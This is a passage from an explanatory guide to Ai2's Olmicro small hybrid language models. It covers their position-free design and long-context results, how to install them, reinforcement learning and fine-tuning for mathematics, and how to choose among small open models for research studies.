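Olmicro has no positional encoding at any stage. Its attention layers get information about order from the recurrent layers, which process tokens in sequence. For example, when two values have the same key, the recurrent state mostly holds the later one. The forgetting factor also indicates order, since older items have usually faded more than recent ones.

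Every block starts with four recurrent layers, so the vectors that reach the first attention layer can already carry information about token order. The model has to learn how to use this information, whereas RoPE supplies distances from the start. It probably learns relative order better than exact distance. A task that requires finding the token exactly 30,000 places back would be hard, but ordinary text rarely requires this.

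This makes the long-context stage simpler, because Ai2 had no rotation speeds to rescale and could keep the architecture the same throughout training. If a checkpoint from that stage behaves differently from an earlier one, researchers therefore know that the training caused the change.

### The evidence from Olmo Hybrid

The best evidence that this works comes from Olmo Hybrid, Olmicro's larger predecessor. Merrill and colleagues trained it with RoPE up to the end of mid-training, then prepared two versions for long texts. In one, they kept RoPE and rescaled it with YaRN. In the other, they removed RoPE, using a method called DroPE, and continued training.

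They tested both on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that software can generate at any length. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) lists 13 tasks in four categories: retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering. A retrieval task may require the model to find a number hidden in unrelated text. Tracing tasks require it to follow a chain of references, and aggregation tasks require it to combine information from all over the text, such as by finding the most common words.

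| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, RoPE rescaled | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B, RoPE rescaled | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B, RoPE removed | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

At 64K, the hybrid without RoPE scores 14.1 points higher than Olmo 3. The hybrid with RoPE is 6.0 points ahead, and removing RoPE adds the other 8.1. The 8.1-point gain is more reliable because it comes from comparing two versions of one model. Part of the 6.0-point gain may come from training rather than the change in layers, because Olmo Hybrid had 100 billion tokens of long-context training and Olmo 3 7B had 50 billion.

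Removing RoPE lowers the score by about 1.5 points at 8K and 16K, and helps mainly on the longest inputs. Between 32K and 64K, the rescaled hybrid loses 7.8 points, while the version without RoPE loses only 1.2. Someone who works with texts of ten or twenty pages would have little reason to prefer the version without RoPE.

How far this applies to Olmicro is uncertain. Olmo Hybrid was trained with RoPE for trillions of tokens before it was removed, and it may have kept behavior that a model trained without positional encoding never develops. It is also more than twice the size of the largest Olmicro model and has three recurrent layers per attention layer. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) argues that seemingly minor architectural choices can affect long-context extension, so a design that does well on short texts may need its own test on long ones.

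### Olmicro's results at 32,768 tokens

Ai2 tested Olmicro on RULER and on HELMET, which covers question answering, retrieval and learning from examples in the prompt. Both tests used inputs of 32,768 tokens, half the model's maximum. According to Local Model Watch, Olmicro did better than many base models of similar size. But oaoage notes that newer hybrids such as Qwen3.5 have higher overall scores at that length.

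Qwen3.5 also combines Gated DeltaNet with attention, so its lead is no argument against hybrids.

Neither result covers the second half of the range, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, where about half of the rescaled Olmo Hybrid's total decline occurred. Olmicro has no RoPE, so there is reason to hope for the gentler decline. Running RULER at 65,536 tokens would test this with little compute, and it would be interesting to repeat the test across the five sizes.

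In Ai2's experiments on long-context extension, scores on RULER and HELMET correlated closely. The models were trained on one trillion tokens and then another 50 billion in a final phase. Both scores also correlated with LongPPL, which measures how well a model predicts the tokens that depend on distant text. Ordinary prediction loss is a poor substitute because it averages over all tokens. If 1% of tokens depend on distant text and the loss on those rises from 1 to 5, the average rises by only 0.04.

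### Accepting a long text and using it well

Mai and Attia point out that a model can support long inputs without handling them well, and that earlier long-context models failed even to find one hidden sentence. The distinction is especially important for Olmicro because its limit of 65,536 tokens comes from its training rather than its architecture. The models have no positional encodings, so a longer text may well run without any error message.

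Part of the difficulty is competition between tokens. Suppose the right token's attention score exceeds that of every other token by 10. Its weight among $L$ tokens is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + L - 1}$$

which is 96% for 1,000 tokens but only 25% for 65,536. The other three quarters of the output are then a mixture of irrelevant values. To get back to 96%, the margin would have to grow from 10 to about 14.2, and the model can learn to produce such margins only from long texts.

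The recurrent layers can't easily make up for this, because their states have limited room for exact details. In the 275M model, recalling a name from fifty pages earlier depends largely on two attention layers.

The usable length therefore depends on how many mistakes a researcher can tolerate. If the minimum acceptable RULER score is 85, Olmo 3 7B is usable up to 8K, Olmo Hybrid with rescaled RoPE up to 16K, and Olmo Hybrid without RoPE up to 64K, although all three accept 64K. For a particular project, it is better to test the model on the project's own documents by inserting a known fact at the beginning, middle and end, at several lengths, and checking where the answers start to go wrong.

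### Installing and running a model

Olmicro runs in Hugging Face's `transformers` library or in vLLM, a program for serving many requests quickly. For `transformers`, Local Model Watch lists three packages to install with `pip`:

| Package | Version |
|---|---|
| `torch` | 2.11.0 |
| `transformers` | 5.12 or later, but below 5.16 |
| `flash-linear-attention` | 0.5.2 |

A fresh Python environment is advisable, since installing these versions may replace ones that other projects rely on. The usual `transformers` code for an Nvidia card then looks like this:

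```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "allenai/olmicro-1.4b-base"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, dtype="bfloat16").to("cuda")

inputs = tokenizer("The capital of France is", return_tensors="pt").to("cuda")
output = model.generate(**inputs, max_new_tokens=20)
print(tokenizer.decode(output[0], skip_special_tokens=True))
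```

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows how to load an intermediate checkpoint of Olmo 3 by passing the checkpoint's name to `from_pretrained` as the `revision` argument. Olmicro's checkpoints probably load the same way, and the model's Hugging Face page is the place to look up their names.

vLLM needs a plugin for Olmicro. With the plugin installed, users can run a ready-made script, `scripts/inference/vllm_generate.py`, which Local Model Watch describes. They start it from the main folder of Ai2's code repository by typing `uv run` (uv is a tool that manages Python packages), then the script's path, the model's full name and the prompt in quotation marks.

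These are the problems a new user is most likely to run into:

- **The software doesn't recognise the model.** In `transformers`, the likely cause is a version outside the required range. In vLLM, it is a missing plugin.
- **The model is very slow or won't start on a laptop.** The `flash-linear-attention` package contains fast routines for the recurrent layers, written mainly for graphics chips. A laptop may have enough memory and still lack a chip that can run them.
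- **Memory runs out although the calculation says the text fits.** This often happens when a researcher measures the model's predictions over a whole document instead of generating text. The software may then store a score for every possible token at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of Olmo 3's, that takes 12 GiB for a full-length text, eight times as much as the 2.7B model's cache. Computing the scores in smaller portions avoids it.
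- **vLLM fills the card even with a short prompt.** It reserves most of the free memory for caches when it starts. Lowering its memory limit leaves room for other programs.
- **The model answers and then keeps writing.** This is normal for a base model. A limit on new tokens, or an instruction to the software to stop at the next line break, takes care of it.

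## Training the models further for mathematics

Ai2 tried to improve Olmicro's mathematics with two kinds of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists these and training on human preferences as the three main methods.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on problems paired with finished solutions. It still learns by predicting the next token. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, an account by one of Ai2's researchers, describes the method as very similar to pretraining and mid-training, apart from settings such as the learning rate and a fixed chat format. For a solution with the tokens $s_1, \dots, s_m$, training lowers

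$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(s_i \mid \text{problem}, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

This raises the probability of every step in the solution, including steps the model would almost never have taken by itself. A model can therefore learn new methods, but someone has to supply good solutions, and the model also copies any mistakes in them.

For Olmicro, Ai2 used Dolci 3 Think, a collection of problems with long written-out reasoning. Its name closely matches that of the data Ai2 made for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Ai2 drew on other developers' leading models for that version, so some of what Olmicro learned from the collection probably came from much larger models.

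### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers requires only problems and their final answers. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program compares each attempt's final answer with the correct one. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning.

GRPO is a common algorithm for turning these rewards into training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used it for the experiments described below. It compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

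$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose a model has three approaches to an equation, and only factoring leads to the right answer. In eight attempts it factors twice, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

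| Approach | Attempts | Reward | Push on each attempt | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 25% | 39.5% |
| Trial and error | 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 50% | 38.4% |
| Expanding the brackets | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 25% | 22.2% |

The last column treats the choice of approach as the model's only decision. Each approach has a score $z$ and a probability proportional to $e^z$. The step changes each score by one eighth of the total push on that approach, so the score for factoring rises by $2 \times 1.73 / 8 = 0.43$. A real training step changes the probabilities much less. It also applies the push to every token in an attempt, so a sensible line of algebra becomes less likely if the attempt later goes wrong.

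If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is about 98% at a success rate of 37.4%, the 2.7B model's base score on MATH-500, but only 11% at 1.5%, its base score on AIME 2026. These percentages are only a rough guide because real problems differ in difficulty. Reinforcement learning therefore starts slowly on problems that a model hardly ever solves. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) similarly argues that the success of reinforcement learning depends on the range of outputs that pretraining leaves open for the model to explore.

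### Results of the reinforcement learning runs

Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the base models, an approach that Wolfe says DeepSeek-R1 made popular. Skipping supervised fine-tuning makes it easier to see what reinforcement learning contributes, although the models had probably already seen worked solutions during mid-training.

According to Local Model Watch, 400 training steps more than doubled MATH-500 accuracy at every size. The 2.7B model's accuracy rose from 37.4% to 77.3%, and its score on AIME 2026 rose from 1.5% to 14.5%.

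Local Model Watch gives exact scores only for the 2.7B model. The scores for the other four sizes should be in Ai2's technical report. They matter because a doubled score could be a rise from 5% to 11%, some of which could come from cleaner formatting, or a rise from 30% to 65%, which would be hard to explain that way.

The 2.7B model's gain of 39.9 points on MATH-500 is far too large to be chance, since the standard error of its final score is about 1.9 points. Part of the gain could still come from formatting, because reinforcement learning can quickly teach a base model to stop after its answer and to put the answer where the grading program can extract it. Training a second copy with rewards for correct formatting alone could measure this effect.

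Each model up to 1.4B finished its run in less than seven hours on one node, or at most about a minute per step. If the node had eight B300s, the longest of these runs cost about $250 at the $4.55 per chip-hour used for comparison earlier. Repeating the 1.4B model's mid-training would take more than three times as long.

### The fine-tuned model, and a test with 30 questions

After supervised fine-tuning on Dolci 3 Think, Olmicro 2.7B scored 35% on AIME 2026. Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5 4B scored 38.9%. Supervised fine-tuning did much better on this test than the 400 steps of reinforcement learning, though the comparison is uneven because fine-tuning also gave the model complete solutions to learn from.

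AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 3.9-point gap between Olmicro and Qwen3.5 amounts to little more than one problem. Testers usually run each problem many times and average the results, but this removes only part of the uncertainty. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and testers run each of $n$ problems $m$ times, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n\,m}}$$

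The first term comes from the choice of problems, and the second from luck in the individual attempts. More attempts shrink only the second.

The first term is largest when the model always solves some problems and never solves the others. With an average of 35%, the standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{30}} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9 points. If all the problems were equally hard for the model, the first term would be zero, and 32 attempts at each would bring the error down to about 1.5 points. Real tests fall somewhere in between, usually with some problems that a model nearly always solves and others that it nearly never does.

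Comparing two models on the same 30 problems is more precise than this suggests, because a hard set lowers both scores. But even if the models' success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 5.6 points. In that case, testers would need about 245 problems, or eight years of AIME, for a gap of 3.9 points to be twice its standard error. The two models did about equally well, and this test can't show which is better at competition problems.

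Size alone doesn't explain why Olmicro stopped at 35%. *VibeThinker-3B* (Zhang, 2026) reports 94.3% on the same test for a model with three billion parameters, after much longer post-training that included fine-tuning, reinforcement learning in several subjects, and further training on the model's own outputs. Zhang proposes that reasoning with checkable answers fits into a small model, while broad factual knowledge needs many parameters. If that is right, post-training should narrow the gap between Olmicro's sizes more in mathematics than in general knowledge. Researchers could test this by giving all five models the same post-training.

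### Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning?

In the factoring example, the model already knew the right approach and learned to choose it more often. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever does more than this. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45% because it solves the first problem more reliably, but its average pass@64 has fallen from 99.9% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

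*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this kind of pattern across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. It concludes that the base model already contained all the trained model's reasoning paths, and that training removed some other correct paths. If this holds generally, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at choosing among reasoning paths it already had.

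A simple version of this idea is sharpening, in which training raises every probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, squaring the probabilities raises its accuracy to

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2} \approx 73\%$$

Sharpening makes already common answers more common, whether they are right or wrong. If a wrong answer had the 40% and the correct one had 10%, the same operation would lower accuracy from 10% to 4.5%.

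When $k$ is large, pass@k can overstate a model's ability because it also counts lucky answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 256 tries about 23% of the time. A base model's high pass@k score is therefore much stronger evidence of mathematical ability if someone has also checked the reasoning.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers evidence to the contrary. Its method uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate the new reasoning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. But the teacher introduced the new reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a model can discover it through trial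 and error alone, and it is compatible with the 2025 finding about ordinary reinforcement learning.

#### Evidence from chess

Shen and colleagues studied chess because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, so researchers can measure how training changes the probability of each one. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of play that serve as written-out reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

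On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On harder ones, it more often brought an unlikely correct move into the model's top three, but it also strengthened more wrong moves. Shen and colleagues tried to describe the change as simple sharpening, in which all probabilities are raised to the same power, but the fit was only moderate and the best power varied widely between positions.

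Pass@1 rose throughout training, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat, and sometimes fell slightly, in all but the smallest of the four models tested this way. More pretraining was often a better use of computation for improving pass@16.

These results and the 2025 study conflict less than they seem to. Shen and colleagues call a move unlikely if its probability is below 5%. If a move has a probability of 1%, a base model has about a 92% chance of finding it at least once in 256 attempts, so a pass@256 test would usually count it as already present. Whether raising its probability from 1% to 80% counts as teaching depends partly on how teaching is defined.

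A new combination of steps can reasonably count as a new skill, even if the model could already perform each step. If a puzzle requires three moves and the model has a 1% chance of making each one, it finds the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so reinforcement learning on that puzzle would almost never produce a reward. But the model could learn the individual moves from easier puzzles. Once it had an 80% chance of making each move, it would solve the hard puzzle about half the time. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, which argues that reinforcement learning combines existing skills into new ones in this way.

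Among the chess models, those with a lower pretraining loss consistently scored higher after reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more text improved faster during it. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with 14 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens. A better starting point would help whether reinforcement learning selects existing skills or builds on them, so these results don't settle the dispute.

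### Improvement under wrong rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially on MATH-500 and AIME even when trained with rewards that were random, depended only on formatting, or went to incorrect answers, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts. Such rewards can't have taught the models any mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability in some form.

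*Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that the models had memorised test questions and answers, and that training activated this memory. Another possible explanation is the training algorithm. Random rewards are as likely to make a good attempt more probable as less probable, so their effects should cancel out on average. But many versions of GRPO use clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, so the effects may not cancel exactly. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's outputs are. If it concentrates them on the most common answer, and that answer is often right, accuracy rises as in the sharpening example.

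*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards deliberately, as a way to find abilities that a model already has but seldom shows. It applies them to checkpoints of OLMo 2, tested on synthetic school math problems:

- Early in pretraining, the model barely improves under either random or correct rewards.
- Later checkpoints improve when the rewards are correct.
- During mid-training, some runs reach high accuracy even with random rewards.

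If the synthetic problems are new to the model, memorised answers are a less likely explanation here than for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500. The simpler explanation is that the model had already learned most of what it needed during mid-training.

So Olmicro's rise from 37.4% to 77.3% doesn't by itself show how much the model learned from its rewards. A run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings would help measure this. If that run gained 15 points, for example, about 25 of Olmicro's 39.9 points would depend on the rewards being correct.

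### How Olmicro could help settle the question

Because Olmicro's training data is public, researchers can compare the gains on MATH-500 problems that appear in it with the gains on those that don't. AIME 2026 offers a further check because its problems date from February 2026, three months after Ai2 released the data for Olmo 3. If Olmicro's base models were trained on that data, they can't have memorised the answers. The rise from 1.5% to 14.5% on AIME 2026 is then better evidence of reasoning than the larger gain on MATH-500, as long as Ai2 didn't use the AIME problems for reinforcement learning.

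*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) uses mathematics to examine when during training a model becomes able to learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Running the same reinforcement learning from successive Olmicro checkpoints would show whether this happens at a similar stage in all five sizes, and whether mid-training makes it happen suddenly.

The most direct test would be to repeat mid-training with the worked solutions replaced by other text, then give the original and altered models the same reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out skills from mid-training, the altered model should gain much less than the original. If the altered model catches up, and solves problems it had never solved in hundreds of attempts beforehand, reinforcement learning must have taught it something new.

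Trying this on the 275M model would need the least compute. That model may be too weak to earn many rewards on MATH-500, so simple word problems would be better. Ai2's release has no post-training code, so researchers would also have to set up their own reinforcement learning. They should first check that their setup roughly reproduces the published gains on an unaltered model.

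## Choosing a small open model for a study

Olmicro is one of about a dozen open releases that a researcher with a small budget might consider. It is best to start with what the study requires, since a high test score doesn't help if the study needs training data that wasn't released.

### Questions to ask, in order

The first consideration is the training data. To claim that a model learned something from a certain kind of text, a researcher has to be able to search that text, which rules out Falcon-H1, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 for such studies. Researchers who only examine how a finished network works can still use them.

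Any study of when or in what order a model learns also needs checkpoints, and their timing can matter more than their number. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* follows Pythia from its first training step, but its series of OLMo 2 7B checkpoints starts at step 1,000 and misses anything that happened earlier.

If the study compares model sizes, the models should share a training recipe. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a paper on methods for finding out what parts of a network do, covers several model families but tests the effect of size only within each family.

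Some studies also need repeated runs. Every training run starts from random parameters, usually with the text in random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Suppose an ability appears after 300 billion tokens in one size and after 250 billion in another, and that the timing varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 40 billion. With $n$ runs of each size, the standard error of the difference is

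$$40\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \text{ billion tokens}$$

With one run each, the uncertainty in the difference is 57 billion, which is larger than the difference. With ten runs each, the uncertainty is 18 billion, and the difference is probably real. Olmicro has one run per size. Adding nine full runs of the 275M model would cost about $8,100, at the earlier estimate of $900 each.

The architecture matters if the study relies on existing tools or findings. A program that displays attention weights works on every layer of a standard transformer, but on only six of Olmicro 2.7B's 30 layers. However, a researcher testing whether a finding on transformers also holds for hybrids needs a model like Olmicro.

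If none of this matters, choose the strongest model that fits the hardware, and don't judge strength by size. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), which tests small models as agents, notes that a 4.7-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had outscored a 35.5-billion-parameter model from another developer on the same 18 tasks. (The larger model uses only about three billion of its parameters for each token.)

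### The candidates

Among the table's entries, PolyPythias is a 2025 extension of Pythia with ten runs at each of five sizes, including the originals. Marin is an open development project that began at Stanford, and Apertus is a multilingual family from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre.

| Release | Sizes | Training data | Intermediate checkpoints | Comparing sizes | Design |
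|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro | 275M to 2.7B | Public | Yes | One recipe, more text for larger models | Gated DeltaNet and attention |
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | Public | Yes | One recipe, same text | Standard transformer |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | Public | Yes | One recipe, ten seeds per size | Standard transformer |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1B, with relatives from 7B to 32B | Public | Yes | Large gap between 1B and 7B | Standard transformer |
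| SmolLM3 | 3B | Public | Yes | One size only | Transformer |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | Public | Yes | Two sizes | Transformer, mostly sliding-window attention |
| Marin | 8B and 32B | Public | Yes | Recipe changed during training | Transformer |
| Apertus | 8B and 70B | Public | Yes | Two sizes | Transformer |
| Falcon-H1 | 0.5B to 34B | Private | No | Finished models only | Mamba2 and attention |
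| Qwen3.5, small models | 0.75B, 1.9B and 4.7B | Private | No | Finished models only | Gated DeltaNet and attention |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Private | No | Distilled | Transformer, mostly sliding-window attention |
| Llama 3.2, text models | 1B and 3B | Private | No | Distilled | Transformer |

Developers add and remove files after a release, and new small models come out every few months, so it is worth checking a model's own page before relying on its entry here for a project.

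For a study that needs one small, fairly modern transformer with a documented history, OLMo 2 1B is probably a better choice than Olmicro. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B* names the data for both training stages and says that the code, checkpoints and logs are public. The model is less useful for studying the effects of model size, because the others on Ai2's *OLMo 2* page have 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

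### Why distillation spoils size comparisons

In ordinary training, the model is penalized by $-\log p(w)$, where $w$ is the token that really comes next and $p(w)$ is the probability the model gave it. In pure distillation, the penalty is

$$-\sum_{w} q(w)\log p(w)$$

where $q(w)$ is the teacher's probability for each possible token. This is lowest when $p$ equals $q$, so the student learns to copy the teacher's probabilities, including its mistakes. Developers often combine the two penalties.

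Suppose a document says that a bridge opened in 1931, but the teacher never learned this and gives 1931 a probability of 3%. Ordinary training pushes the student towards 100% each time the sentence appears, whereas pure distillation pushes it towards 3%. A researcher who counted how often the sentence appeared would wrongly conclude that the student was bad at learning facts.

Conversely, the student can learn a fact that is missing from its training text. If the text says that a novelist grew up in poverty, the teacher may give "Norwich" a high probability after "grew up in", and the student can learn the novelist's home town from that probability.

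A teacher can also help some model sizes more than others. Suppose a 1B and a 4B model would score 40 and 52 if trained on text alone, and distillation adds eight points to the smaller model and three to the larger. The scores become 48 and 55, so the effect of size appears to be seven points instead of twelve. Measuring how much of each score came from the teacher would require training both sizes again without it.

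Of the two distilled families in the table, Llama 3.2 is especially awkward because researchers often extend the series with the older Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained without distillation. *Whose Effect Is It?* does this when measuring how much a model's output can change when researchers alter part of its internal vectors. On the median task, the greatest achievable change was 41% larger in the biggest Llama model than in the smallest, compared with 30% for Qwen2.5 and 24% for Pythia. Llama had the greatest growth even though its models covered the narrowest range of sizes. That may be a real property of the family, or it may partly reflect the switch from distilled to ordinary training.

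Olmicro avoids the direct form of this problem. Its mid-training text probably includes material written by larger models, but researchers can find it in the data and retrain without it.

### Why starting at 7B is expensive

Olmo 3, Marin and Apertus are stronger than Olmicro and just as open, but their smallest models have seven or eight billion parameters. Skila AI's *AI2's OLMo Hybrid Trained in 6 Days on 512 GPUs* (2026) reports that pretraining Olmo Hybrid, also a 7B model, took 6.19 days. That is about 76,000 chip-hours, or $346,000 at the $4.55 per chip-hour used earlier. An experiment that changes the data from the beginning would cost this much for each version, compared with about $900 for Olmicro 275M.

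Memory is another obstacle. Common training setups need about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for the optimizer's two running averages. Olmicro 275M therefore needs 4.4 GB, Olmicro 2.7B needs 43 GB, and a 7B model needs 112 GB, before counting the intermediate results of each training step. Olmicro 275M fits on a good consumer graphics card, and Olmicro 2.7B fits on one 80 GB server chip. A 7B model has to be spread over several chips or trained with memory-saving methods that are slower or change the training.

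Shorter experiments at 7B are still affordable. Continuing training from a checkpoint for ten billion tokens takes about $4.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which would cost around $470 at 50% utilization. A group with access to a server could reasonably use Olmo 3 for a few such runs and keep Olmicro for experiments that start from scratch or need many repetitions.

### A study of when models memorize facts

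Suppose a researcher wants to know how many times a fact must appear in the training text before a model can recall it, and whether larger models need fewer repetitions. The study needs searchable training text, checkpoints and several model sizes, so the realistic choices are Pythia, PolyPythias and Olmicro.

Pythia is useful because all its sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, and its regular checkpoints are only about two billion tokens apart. But the effect of a fact's frequency was largely absent in Pythia models below 2.8 billion parameters. The largest PolyPythias model has 410 million parameters, so extra seeds would mostly confirm that frequency has little effect at that size.

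Olmicro is the better choice here. Its models were trained on far more text, and the separate training stages let the researcher check whether a model learns a fact during mid-training that it hadn't learned in pretraining. The main drawback is that the checkpoints are about 6.4 billion tokens apart on average. If a fact occurs once per billion tokens, the model is trained on it about six times between two checkpoints, and the researcher can't tell which occurrence made the difference.

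Researchers who need more closely spaced checkpoints can resume training from an earlier one and save more often. The training states let them follow Ai2's original run closely. Training the 275M model on 6.4 billion tokens takes about four and a half hours on one H100 and costs around $9.

For a study of how model size affects word-for-word memorization of particular passages, however, Pythia is the better suite, because training every size on the same text matters more than general ability.

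### A product that solves coding tasks on a phone

A phone app that writes and repairs short programs instead needs a model that follows instructions, writes correct code and leaves enough memory for everything else the phone is running. Its developer doesn't need the training history.

Olmicro 2.7B is small enough to run on a phone. Phone software usually compresses weights to about four bits each, a process called quantization, which would reduce the model to roughly 1.4 GB. But Olmicro is a base model without published post-training, and it writes worse code than Qwen2.5 3B, which is two generations old. A developer would have to train Olmicro to follow instructions and improve its coding to match Qwen2.5 3B, with no obvious benefit to users.

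The small Qwen3.5 models are a better place to start. At four bits per weight, the 4.7B model takes about 2.4 GB and the 1.9B model about 1 GB. If the phone reads 50 GB per second from memory, the 4.7B model can produce at most about 21 tokens per second and the 1.9B model about 53. IBM's Granite 4.2, with 3.7 billion parameters, is another candidate. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* ran all of these on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, which is encouraging, although other apps also use a phone's memory.

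The developer should run the 4.7B model on a few dozen real tasks with automatic tests. If it is too slow and the 1.9B model still solves enough of the tasks, the developer should switch to the 1.9B model. If users normally have an internet connection, a larger model on a server will do much better than either.

### Whether Ai2 will continue Olmo

Research groups often build on one model family for years, so Ai2's future also matters to them. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in March 2026. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that he was joining Microsoft's Superintelligence team with several colleagues, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led the Olmo project. GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, among them the core of the Olmo team. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures" and said its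 mission was unchanged. Ten people are about 5% of Ai2's staff of roughly 200, but these ten were a much larger share of those with experience training Olmo models.

Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", but said that work on Olmo would continue. Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, is replacing its general annual funding with grants for individual proposals. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that they expected these grants to favour AI applications over open foundation models, but the fund said it was still developing its strategies. Ai2's 2026 programmes were fully funded, so the change would probably first have an effect in 2027.

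Ai2 also leads a separate five-year project to build fully open models for American scientists. The NSF, the US government's science funding agency, is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, an average of about $30 million a year. One successful training run for each of the five Olmicro sizes costs around $125,000 by the earlier estimate, so Ai2 can afford more suites of this size if it has the staff to design them.

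In June 2026, a researcher asked publicly whether Ai2 was giving up on training models from scratch. Ai2's spokesman denied that Olmo was finished, and its releases since then support him. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes Ai2's training software as "one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo". The software is meant for mixture-of-experts models with up to trillions of parameters, which use only some of those parameters for each token. Two months later, Ai2 released Olmicro, which it trained from scratch.

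It is unclear from Olmicro and Olmo-core 3 whether Ai2 will finish another large model. Olmicro is weak evidence because training all five models took about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, less than half as many as Olmo 3 7B. Olmo-core 3 is better evidence of Ai2's plans for large models, but Ai2 would also need a budget and a team to train a trillion-parameter model. If the next Olmo is that large, it will be of little use to researchers who need a model they can retrain.

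A study based on Olmicro doesn't depend on Ai2 releasing a successor. The licence allows anyone to keep and share copies, and researchers still use Pythia more than three years after its release. The supporting software will probably age faster than the models. Olmicro's installation instructions already exclude `transformers` 5.16 and later. For a long project, it's worth saving the exact software versions along with the checkpoints and data.

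## Running an experiment on the checkpoints

Researchers can use Olmicro's checkpoints for three kinds of study. In an observing study, they run the same test on many checkpoints and plot when an ability appears. In a branching study, they start from one checkpoint, change the data or the training method, and compare the result with an unchanged run. In a tracing study, they look for the training text behind something the model does. Observing takes the least compute because it involves no training, but it shows only what happened and in what order. To find out why, researchers usually have to change something.

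### Observing: when an ability appears

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* examines when Pythia and Olmo 3 learn grammar. The researchers gave each checkpoint the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to a correct and an incorrect ending, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". The full stop rules out continuations such as "book clubs". They wrote 32 such pairs for verbs, nouns and pronouns.

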